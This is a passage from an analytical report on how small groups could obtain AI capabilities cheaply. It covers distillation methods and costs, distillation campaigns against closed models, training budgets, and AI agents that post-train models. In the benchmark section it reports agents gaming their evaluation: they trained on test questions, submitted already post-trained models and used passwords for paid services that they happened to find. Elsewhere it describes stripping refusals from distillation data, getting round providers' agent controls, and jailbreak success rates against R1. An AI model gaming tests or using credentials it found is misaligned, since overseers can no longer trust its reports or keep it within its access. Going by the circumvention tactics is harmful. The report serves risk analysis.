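Better data is the largest of Byrnes's software factors, and a small group can easily get some of it. Nanochat's training text is FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. But the leading companies also spend billions of dollars a year on material from human experts, and they don't publish it.

Epoch AI also thinks that data explains much of the progress. DeepSeek V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold gain per year would make the newer methods about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI finds this hard to attribute to changes in architecture alone, because the two models are not radically different in design. It adds that capabilities rose in the year before its February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

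One of Byrnes's readers objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations, while DeepSeek and Moonshot had published dozens more, including an optimiser that the reader thought was worth another factor of two. A member of the team fairly replied that these came after mid-2023, the end of the period studied. But that also makes the experiments little guide to the methods a group would use today.

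The biggest omission is reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks it is probably scale-dependent, because training can strengthen what works only if the model occasionally succeeds at the task, and a very weak model never does. The minimum scale still seems to be within a funded group's reach. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, whose pretraining would cost less than $5 million at $2 per H100-hour.

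Discovering a scale-dependent method is harder than using one, because the method may appear useless in a small test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the most important past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A small group would probably have to wait until a larger developer published such a method or somebody leaked it. A group that adapts an open-weight model doesn't need the method, because the weights already contain what the original developer gained from a large run.

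## What distillation transfers and when it still needs a provider

A small group can also benefit from someone else's large training run without having the weights, by training its own model on the larger model's output. What the smaller model learns depends on how much of that output the group can see, and providers control this for their own models.

### Probabilities, written answers and grades

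At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce all of these probabilities. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the loss as

**loss = −Σ q(a) × log p(a)**

where q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, p(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the teacher gives three candidate words 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is 0.89, and it would fall to 0.80 if the student matched the teacher exactly. In ordinary pretraining, the student learns only which word actually came next. The teacher's probabilities also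 show how reasonable the other words were, so the student learns more from each token.

A simpler method is to collect the teacher's written answers to a set of prompts and fine-tune the student to predict them:

**loss = −Σ log p(y_t | prompt and earlier tokens)**

Here y_t is the token at position t in the teacher's answer. *SODA* (2026) calls this the dominant approach when the teacher is a closed model. The student is trained only on the tokens the teacher chose, without the probabilities behind each choice. Averaged over many sampled answers, this loss equals the previous one, so training has the same objective but a noisier signal.

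Both methods have a weakness if the student practises only on text it didn't write. Song and Zheng give the example of a student that makes a wrong step in a mathematical solution. The teacher's solution doesn't contain that mistake, so it doesn't show how to recover from it. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the answer's length, so an answer ten times as long accumulates a hundred times the error.

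On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer and the teacher grade it. A common grade for each token is

**grade = log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)**

If the student wrote a token that it gave a 30% chance and the teacher gave a 3% chance, the grade is −2.3, and training makes that token less likely in that position. A positive grade makes the token more likely.

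Probability matching and token-by-token grading require the teacher's probabilities. Providers don't give customers enough of this information, so in practice both methods require the teacher's weights. Training on the teacher's written answers requires only an account. Researchers have also found ways to approximate grading with text alone. One method, which *SODA* describes as adversarial training, trains another model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's and rewards the student for answers that pass as the teacher's. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoOPD*, instead ask the closed teacher for written feedback. They give this feedback to another model, whose probabilities they can read, and use those probabilities to grade the student's tokens.

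| Method | What the group needs from the teacher | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Its probability for every candidate token | No |
| Training on written answers | Text | Yes |
| Grading each token the student writes | Its probability for that token | No |
| Written feedback or comparison | Text | Yes |

### Who pays for the teacher

Distillation is cheap mainly because someone else has already trained the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied probability matching in pretraining, using students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. Simplified with the six-times rule, their formula for the total compute is

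**FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T**

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_T is the number the teacher trained on. The three terms cover training the student, running the teacher to get its probabilities, and training the teacher.

Suppose a group distils a 70-billion-parameter teacher, trained on 15 trillion tokens, into an 8-billion-parameter student using 1 trillion tokens. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, training the student costs about $70,000 and running the teacher costs about $200,000. Training the teacher would have cost $9 million, or 97% of the combined cost of all three.

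Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only when the teacher already exists or has other uses, and when the student's compute stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Given enough data or compute, ordinary training always does at least as well. A group that needs only one student model would therefore do better to train it directly than to train a teacher first.

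They also found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, and that improving the teacher past a certain point makes the student worse, because the student can no longer imitate it well. This is called the capacity gap. The experiments measured loss on English web text, so they don't show how well a student learns skills such as multi-step reasoning.

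### From style to reasoning

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT suggested that students didn't pick up such skills. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that imitation improved an open model's style and its ability to follow instructions, but did much less for its factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters often failed to notice the difference. The researchers concluded that the base model limited what imitation could achieve, and that a company with a strong base model was fairly safe from imitators.

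*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training DeepSeek's V3 base model with reinforcement learning alone to make the reasoning model R1-Zero. This training raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. During the run, the model generated about 5.3 million answers, 512 in each of 10,400 steps. After further training stages, the finished R1 scored 79.8%.

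DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller open models on R1's output. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the ones based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 were trained on about 800,000 samples. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning to the same base model, it scored 47%, and the improved method in *DAPO* (2025) reached 50%. Distillation was also cheap, at about $1,100 in computing for one pass through the samples if they averaged 5,000 tokens.

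Other researchers used far less data. *s1* (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on 1,000 examples with reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The fine-tuned model scored 56.7% on AIME and 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used R1's answers to 920 old AIME problems, including the one in seven that R1 got wrong. It reports that the student could do better than a model trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point.

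A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics. Most likely, the base model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length and check its steps. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 included little of this step-by-step reasoning, and the open base models of the time knew less. So the older finding that the base model limits what distillation can achieve may still hold, with a much higher limit. Teaching a skill that depends on knowledge the base model lacks would take much more data.

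Results on newer contests suggest that the gains from distillation are real and not just the result of old test questions leaking into the training data. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter R1 student with the Qwen2.5-Math model it was built on. Across eight sets of competition problems, the base model averaged 0.8% and the student 33.7%. On AIME 2026, held a year after DeepSeek released the student, they scored 0.2% and 43.1%. The base model's lack of practice at answering questions may explain part of the gap, but it leaves most of it unexplained, since a general Qwen2.5 model of the same size that had been tuned to follow instructions averaged only 6.9% across the eight sets.

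### Evidence of distillation from closed models

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning |
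| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in late June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of.

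In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated how much training data this represented. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. By comparison, Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek's share was so small that Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model.

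The NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in September. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's account. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government probably knows about it. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure omits the cost of the distilled data.

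Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but all three came out after R1's release in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 later that year, which could account for some of the list, but Sonnet 4.5 didn't come out until late September, after the period the advisory gives. The agencies may have good evidence that they can't publish, but the list alone can't show what was used to train the original R1.

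Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents from Chinese organisations, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan trained a smaller model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents.

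These documents are the best public evidence that the practice is widespread, since the researchers had no reason to exaggerate it. But they mostly describe individual projects and don't show how much distillation contributed to any company's best model.

### The Chinese defence and the dispute over its importance

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique and said that some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of double standards and of trying to preserve a monopoly on computing power. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had been more conciliatory at talks in Chengdu in July, when they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but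 made no firm commitments.

The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. Anthropic and the US agencies call it legitimate in itself, and Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. But this doesn't answer the complaint about access, because Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their weights for others to use, while Anthropic restricts who can use Claude and whether they can train competing models on its answers.

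A US official told Reuters that the US government regards large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) favours sanctions on companies that obtain access by fraud, but expects that stopping these companies would only slow Chinese progress.

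*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues for that view on technical grounds. It says developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a start on a new kind of problem. The big improvements come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, and another model's answers are a poor substitute for those attempts. R1-Zero was trained without even the distilled start, though less efficiently. The post adds that American companies get similar data by paying human experts to write out their reasoning, and that Chinese companies could do the same at home. Zyphra also uses distillation, so the author has practical experience of the method and an interest in defending it.

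Lambert agrees that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows, but disputes one of the US government's main examples. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3. Neither side has published evidence that would settle this.

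Nobody outside these companies can compare the same Chinese model with and without American data. The nearest substitute is DeepSeek's own experiments, and their results are mixed. With a 32-billion-parameter model, distillation beat reinforcement learning by more than 20 points. With the much larger V3, reinforcement learning alone got within two points of the finished R1. A large developer can therefore reach this level without a reasoning model to copy, but a developer limited to a small model benefits greatly from one. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that restricting the best US models would set back independent Chinese companies more than the technology giants. A small group has even fewer alternatives than the independent companies, so losing access to a teacher would probably hurt it more.

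### Whether refusals carry over

Anthropic warns that models distilled without its permission are unlikely to keep its safeguards. Some safeguards, such as classifiers and account monitoring, can't carry over at all because they run on the provider's computers and aren't part of the model being distilled.

Trained refusals could carry over, but only if the training data includes them. A dataset of thousands of coding answers contains no examples of the teacher refusing to help with a weapon. If the teacher did refuse some requests, whoever runs the distillation could delete those examples before training, and can also add new restrictions. Anthropic believes that DeepSeek used Claude to write inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from topics censored in China.

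Other habits carry over by accident. Lambert notes that some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude because the answers they trained on contain that claim. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) warns that more efficient distillation could also spread a closed model's undesirable behaviour to cheaper models. A student might likewise pick up some of its teacher's caution if nobody removed it. None of these sources measures how often a distilled student refuses requests compared with its teacher.

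An open-weight teacher model may rarely refuse requests, so a student model distilled from it may learn few refusals. DeepSeek tested R1 on 1,120 safety questions, with and without the filter the company uses in its own service.

| | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| R1 alone, with jailbreaks | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with the filter, with jailbreaks | 4.3% | 87.3% |

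Anyone who downloads R1 gets it without the filter. R1 answered most of the ordinary questions safely, often with a warning, and a student model trained on those answers might learn to do the same. But a group that wanted dangerous answers could get them from R1 fairly easily and train a student on them.

### When the provider drops out

As long as only closed models have a capability, a group that wants to distil it has to get answers from a provider. The provider can refuse dangerous questions, which keeps those answers out of the training data. General skills such as coding are harder to protect, because the provider can't easily refuse requests that customers pay for. It can still close accounts, and the US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

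Providers can also hide a model's reasoning and show only the final answer. The *s1* paper relied on Gemini's visible reasoning. Google soon hid it, and Lambert thinks this was probably for fear of distillation. Anyone repeating the experiment with a later Gemini model would have had less to copy. But R1 was available by then, its reasoning was fully visible, and no provider could withdraw it.

These controls have to work against every distiller, including companies with far more money and expertise than a small group. If one of them copies a capability and publishes the weights, everyone else can get it without using the original provider. Anthropic makes this point about openly released distilled models. Kimi K3, which has open weights, is an example if the agencies are right about it.

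An open-weight teacher also offers more than a closed one. Because the group can read the teacher's probabilities, it can train the student to match them or have the teacher grade the student's work token by token. Before collecting answers, it can also train the teacher to stop refusing requests. And the group doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model that matches the frontier, because the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Lambert reports that the leading open projects have struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best.

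If an open-weight model already has the dangerous capability, a group can run it as it is. Distillation would only produce a smaller version that is cheaper to use. Distillation matters more when the open model has only part of what the group needs, such as strong general reasoning, and the group can add the rest with its own training.

A provider's controls therefore matter more in some subjects than in others. Lambert points out that many models are good enough at mathematics to learn from, so a developer loses little if any one of them becomes unavailable. In research-level physics, US companies were still far ahead on the CritPt benchmark in mid-2026, so a developer starting out would gain much more from a closed model's answers.

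## What a small group would pay in full

Even with open weights or a good teacher model to start from, a small group has to pay for engineers, experiments, data and failed attempts, beyond the training run itself. The costs developers publish rarely include these expenses, so a group that budgeted from those figures would probably run out of money.

### What documented runs cost

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects figures for many recent models. The table includes some of these, along with figures from DeepSeek and two small American companies, Prime Intellect and Arcee. It also includes nanochat, a very cheap model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2. Where a developer gave no cost, the cost in the table is the number of chip-hours multiplied by $2.

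| Model | Chips | Chip-hours | Cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 2,048 H800 | 2.79 million | $5.6 million | All stages of the final run |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 512 H800 | 147,000 | $294,000 | Post-training of V3 |
| MiniMax-M1 (June 2025) | 512 H800 | 258,000 | $530,000 | Reinforcement learning only |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | H100 | 2.1 million | about $4.2 million | Training |
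| Apertus 70B (September 2025) | 4,096 H200-class | about 6 million | about $12 million | Training |
| Prime Intellect INTELLECT-3 (November 2025) | 512 H200 | up to 740,000 | up to $1.5 million | Post-training of a Z.ai model |
| Ai2 Olmo 3.1 32B (December 2025) | 1,024 H100 | 1.38 million | $2.75 million | All stages, by calendar time |
| Arcee Trinity Large (January 2026) | 2,048 B300 | 1.6 million | $20 million | The whole project, with staff and data |
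| nanochat (2026) | 8 H100 | 24 | $73 | One run |

The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. DeepSeek calculated its $5.6 million by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours, training the model to handle long texts took 119,000, and post-training took only 5,000. R1 needed nearly 30 times as much post-training. A group that downloads V3 and repeats the R1 work pays only the $294,000, while one that starts from nothing pays nearly $5.9 million for both.

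The $530,000 figure for MiniMax-M1 is even less complete, because it covers only the reinforcement learning. Before that, MiniMax trained an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. M1 uses 46 billion parameters per token, so by the six-times rule this earlier stage took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP and would cost around $2.9 million, more than five times as much as the reinforcement learning.

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, objects to single dollar figures because converting chip-hours into dollars hides so much. Its *Olmo 3* (2025) instead reports how many days the work took. The $2.75 million in the table comes from *Buy versus Build* and corresponds exactly to 1,024 chips running for 56 days. For a model of this size and amount of text, the compute formula gives about 820,000 chip-hours, some 40% less. The difference includes post-training, tests between stages and time when the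 cluster was not working properly. One post-training step needed about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

Published figures can also be wrong. *Buy versus Build* lists 1,350 H100-hours for training a 9-billion-parameter model for South-East Asian languages on a further 200 billion tokens. To finish in that time, each chip would have had to run at more than twice its peak speed. The developers had eight chips, so 1,350 is probably the number of hours each chip ran. The total would then be 10,800 chip-hours, or about $22,000, which is still very cheap.

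Arcee's figure is the most useful for a small group, since the company has only about 30 people and included almost all its costs. The $20 million covered computing, salaries, data, storage and several smaller models over six months. The formula gives about $1.8 million for the computing for Trinity Large.

### Renting chips in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the chip performance a dollar buys rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These figures use purchase prices and the peak speeds that manufacturers advertise, so a training run may gain less.

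A small group would more likely rent chips, and rental prices rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis described a rush to rent chips early in the year, caused by demand for Claude, heavier use of open models and purchases by newly funded AI companies. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, and the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs $1.9 million rather than $1.4 million.

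Rental prices have risen faster for newer chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices advertised by 75 companies. The median for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. Part of the increase for newer chips probably comes from a change in the mix of chips on offer, because Nvidia's B200 and B300 reached the market only after the series began. Both are expensive, at $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300 in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

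At that price, a B300 costs four times as much to rent as an H100. Its peak speed in the number format commonly used for training is less than three times as high, so a renter who doesn't need the B300's other advantages, such as more memory, may get more for their money from an H100. A group that expects to train for a long time could buy chips instead. An H100 sold for about $26,000 in 2025, or about 13 months' rent at $2.74 an hour, though the buyer also has to pay for servers, electricity and space.

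Gundlach and colleagues assumed that hardware would provide 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year. For someone renting H100s, operations per dollar instead fell by about 40% in the year to October 2026, as the hourly price rose from $1.70, recorded by SemiAnalysis, to $2.74. The true fall may be smaller, because the two price indexes cover different kinds of contract. Higher rental prices slow the spread of capabilities but don't stop it. Under the lowest estimate of catch-up progress, better methods would cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third over the same year, so its cost would still fall by nearly half.

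### What the headline leaves out

DeepSeek said its $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examines how large such costs are by comparing three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had just disclosed their spending in order to sell shares in Hong Kong.

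| Company | Computing for R&D | Share spent on final runs | Total for each $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's FLOP, assuming low utilisation and a rent of $1.50 to $3 an hour, so the shares are uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model, the share would be about 12%, or somewhat more, because they couldn't remove that model's experiments from the total.

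Followers may need fewer experiments because they can see what worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits that pattern, especially since Anthropic accused it of copying Claude on a large scale, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to tell. These companies also compete to sell several products, and some of their experiments were for models that came later. A group that wanted to reproduce one older capability could skip most of that work.

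Smaller projects also run experiments that their main figures exclude. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on reusing the same layers of a network several times, reports language-model experiments that took about 3,700 chip-hours. Its appendix adds that the researchers used another 7,000 on variants and tests they left out, nearly tripling the total. The $73 cost of training nanochat likewise excludes the many earlier runs that Karpathy and others used to refine it.

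Discovering a new method means paying for failed experiments too, but the successful ones have often been cheap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traces 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 to the papers that introduced them, and adds up the compute behind each paper's experiments. Training all the models for the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cost less than $60 at $2 per H100-hour. A quarter of the methods needed almost no FLOP, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and can be tested without training a whole model, though testing some of them still required many chips at once. About half of the 36 methods could have been developed with only eight H100s, and about half with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2.

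Barnett counted only published experiments, and later researchers often had to confirm at great expense that a method still worked in large runs. Among methods that needed significant compute to develop, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the typical method would need 10^24 FLOP to develop, as much as a small group's entire training run. Anyone who copies the method avoids using this development compute.

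Salaries are harder to find in the accounts. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. It couldn't separate staff costs from the other $5.6 billion, much of which must have gone toward serving customers, an expense a small group doesn't have. A small team's wages are easier to estimate directly. Fifteen engineers at $300,000 each cost $4.5 million a year, more than twice the compute bill for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

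### From the headline to the full cost

These pieces give a rough budget:

**full cost ≈ a × final run + staff**

Here a is the total computing bill for each dollar spent on the final run. For an inventor, a group that develops its own methods, figures from the three companies suggest a value between 4 and 10, and 8 is a reasonable guess. For a copier, which follows published methods, 3 might be enough to cover the final run, one failed run, and an equal amount for experiments and post-training. Suppose the copier employs 15 people for one year and the inventor employs 40 for two years, all at $300,000 per person per year, and both pay $2.74 per H100-hour.

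| Final run | Compute bill for that run | Copier's full cost | Inventor's full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.9 million | $10 million (5×) | $39 million (20×) |
| 10^25 FLOP | $19 million | $62 million (3×) | $178 million (9×) |

The multiplier is smaller for the larger run because the team doesn't have to grow with the number of chips. For a model of Trinity Large's size, the copier's budget is about $12 million, well below the $20 million Arcee spent. Arcee used more chip-hours than the formula predicts, used more expensive chips, and trained other models along the way. A copier can therefore expect to pay between 3 and 8 times the headline cost, and an inventor between 9 and 20 times.

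This considerably reduces what a small group can train. With $100 million, a copier with the costs above could afford a run of about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of what it could afford if it spent all the money on one run at $2 an hour. A group with $10 million could afford slightly less than 10^24 FLOP, and one with $1 million couldn't pay the engineers.

The extra cost doesn't delay the spread of a capability for long, because the compute needed keeps falling. If a group has to pay five times as much for a model, it can afford it ln 5 ÷ ln g years later, where g is the factor by which the cost falls each year. That is about 18 months if the cost falls threefold a year, and seven months if it falls 16-fold.

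Adapting an open-weight model avoids most of these expenses. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) was an early warning that this would let malicious groups add capabilities without paying for pretraining. It described several techniques that make adaptation even cheaper. Low-rank adaptation, for example, leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers, about one ten-thousandth as many for GPT-3. Combining this with less precise storage of the weights cut the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold, so the work fits on fewer chips. The software is usually available alongside the weights. At this scale wages are by far the largest cost, and a group that could replace its engineers with AI would save most of its budget.

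### AI agents in place of engineers

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can post-train a model by themselves. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it run programs, edit files and search the web. Each agent received a small base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one H100 GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given test. It got no training data or starter code and had to choose its own method. Pairing four base models with seven tests gave 28 tasks.

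In one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma 3 4B to write short computer programs. Claude found a public dataset, filtered out examples that resembled the test questions, and began training on 203,000 of the rest. The run exceeded its time limit after nearly six hours. Claude cut the training set to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file, and trained again with 30,000. Gemma's test score rose from 0% to 37%. Using Claude cost $4.62, and using the chip cost less than $30.

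In March 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across all the tasks, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had post-trained. The 23.2% slightly overstates the agent's achievement, because the base models reached 18.1% without any training when given a few worked examples before each question. The average also gives extra weight to tests on which the developers' post-training had helped least.

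Agents did far better on some narrow tasks. One trained Gemma to 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own version scored 67%. The agent only had to do well on that test, whereas Google had to make a general-purpose model. A group that wants a single dangerous skill has the same advantage as the agent, provided it can measure success as clearly.

Scores rose quickly during the year. *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese institutions, gives newer results for the same 28 tasks.

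| Agent | Software around the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | Claude Code | 23.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 31.7% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | TrainExplorer | 39.0% |
| Developers' own versions | – | 51.1% |

By November, the best result closed 72% of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions, up from 36% in March. The agent that achieved it was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that no provider can withdraw.

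Ordinary agents tend to choose a familiar method at the start and then adjust only its details. They also tend to change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped. TrainExplorer corrects both problems by giving the agent a library of more than 300 research papers to choose methods from and making it change one component at a time. In a test with one of the base models, the score was 37.8% with both features, 34.2% without the single-change rule and 32.5% without the library.

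Good software around the model may matter as much as the model itself. In March the older GLM-4.7 scored 7.5%, no better than leaving the base models unchanged. In the later comparison, it scored 33.4% with a tool that helps an agent create training data. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many practice tasks, which developers can use to train the agent itself in this skill.

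The benchmark covers much less than a whole project. The models are tiny, the runs are short, the goals are exact, and nobody has to keep a thousand chips working for a month. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a version of the model that its developer had already post-trained, or using passwords for paid AI services that they happened to find. A small group wouldn't mind getting the developer's version, since it can download that too. But an agent that trains on the test questions produces a model that looks skilled but isn't, and a group without an expert might not notice.

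Agents can do more when a person directs them. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a month of research on computer models of living cells, in which AI agents did much of the work. The research cost $7,703, including about $4,040 for 2,020 chip-hours and $3,339 for the DeepSeek models that the agents ran on. That $3,339 is a small fraction of one engineer's monthly pay at the rate assumed above. The total excludes the time of the people who steered the work, so it doesn't show how few experts such a project needs.

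Access controls apply to some of these agents. A provider can refuse to help train a model for making weapons, and can monitor what its agents do. But most post-training work is ordinary programming. A group could have a provider's agent write and test its training software on harmless data, then replace the data without the agent's help. It could also use GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 from the start. When run in the same software, both scored within about a point of Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison omits newer closed models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so providers' agents may have a larger lead than the table shows. While that lead lasts, the controls make a small group's work slower and more expensive.

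### Whether skill is the real barrier

Some people argue that small groups lack skill and secret methods rather than money, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Small developers in Mertens and colleagues' data used compute far less efficiently than most of the large companies, and EngGPT2 cost six times what the formula predicts, partly because of its low utilisation. Reinforcement learning is particularly hard to copy from a paper. Theory gives little guidance on the right settings, so Ai2's researchers had to run several experiments to find them for each new base model. DeepSeek's paper on R1 names 18 core contributors and more than 100 others, many more people than a small group has.

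Epoch AI similarly doubts that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up for the difference by copying their ideas. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Working out what the leader did also takes time, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. This is a good reason to expect followers to stay behind, but the access effect doesn't depend on their catching up, and a few months of extra work would delay it only slightly.

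Secret methods are a stronger barrier for recent capabilities, such as those of Anthropic's 2026 models, because an agent working from published papers can't supply a method that nobody has published. Much of the knowledge behind older capabilities is public. Barnett found 17 notable methods in DeepSeek V3, only five of which DeepSeek had developed itself, and DeepSeek then described the model in detail. Ai2 goes further and releases its data and code. Arcee's 30 people show that a competent small team can turn such knowledge into a large model within six months.

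Arcee could recruit openly, but a group planning an attack would have to find engineers who either shared its aims or didn't know them, and any of them might go to the police. Recruiting may well be the hardest part of the skill barrier to overcome with money. It is also where open-weight agents could help such a group most, because they reduce the number of people who have to know about the plan, and no provider sees what the agents do.

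## How much training a dangerous capability needs

A small group with $100 million that copies published methods can afford a training run of about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Training a model to write convincing fraudulent emails takes far less compute than that, but training one to break into a well-defended company network probably still takes more. The cost of training a dangerous model depends on the specific danger, and for most dangers nobody has published a figure.

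### Breaking into company networks

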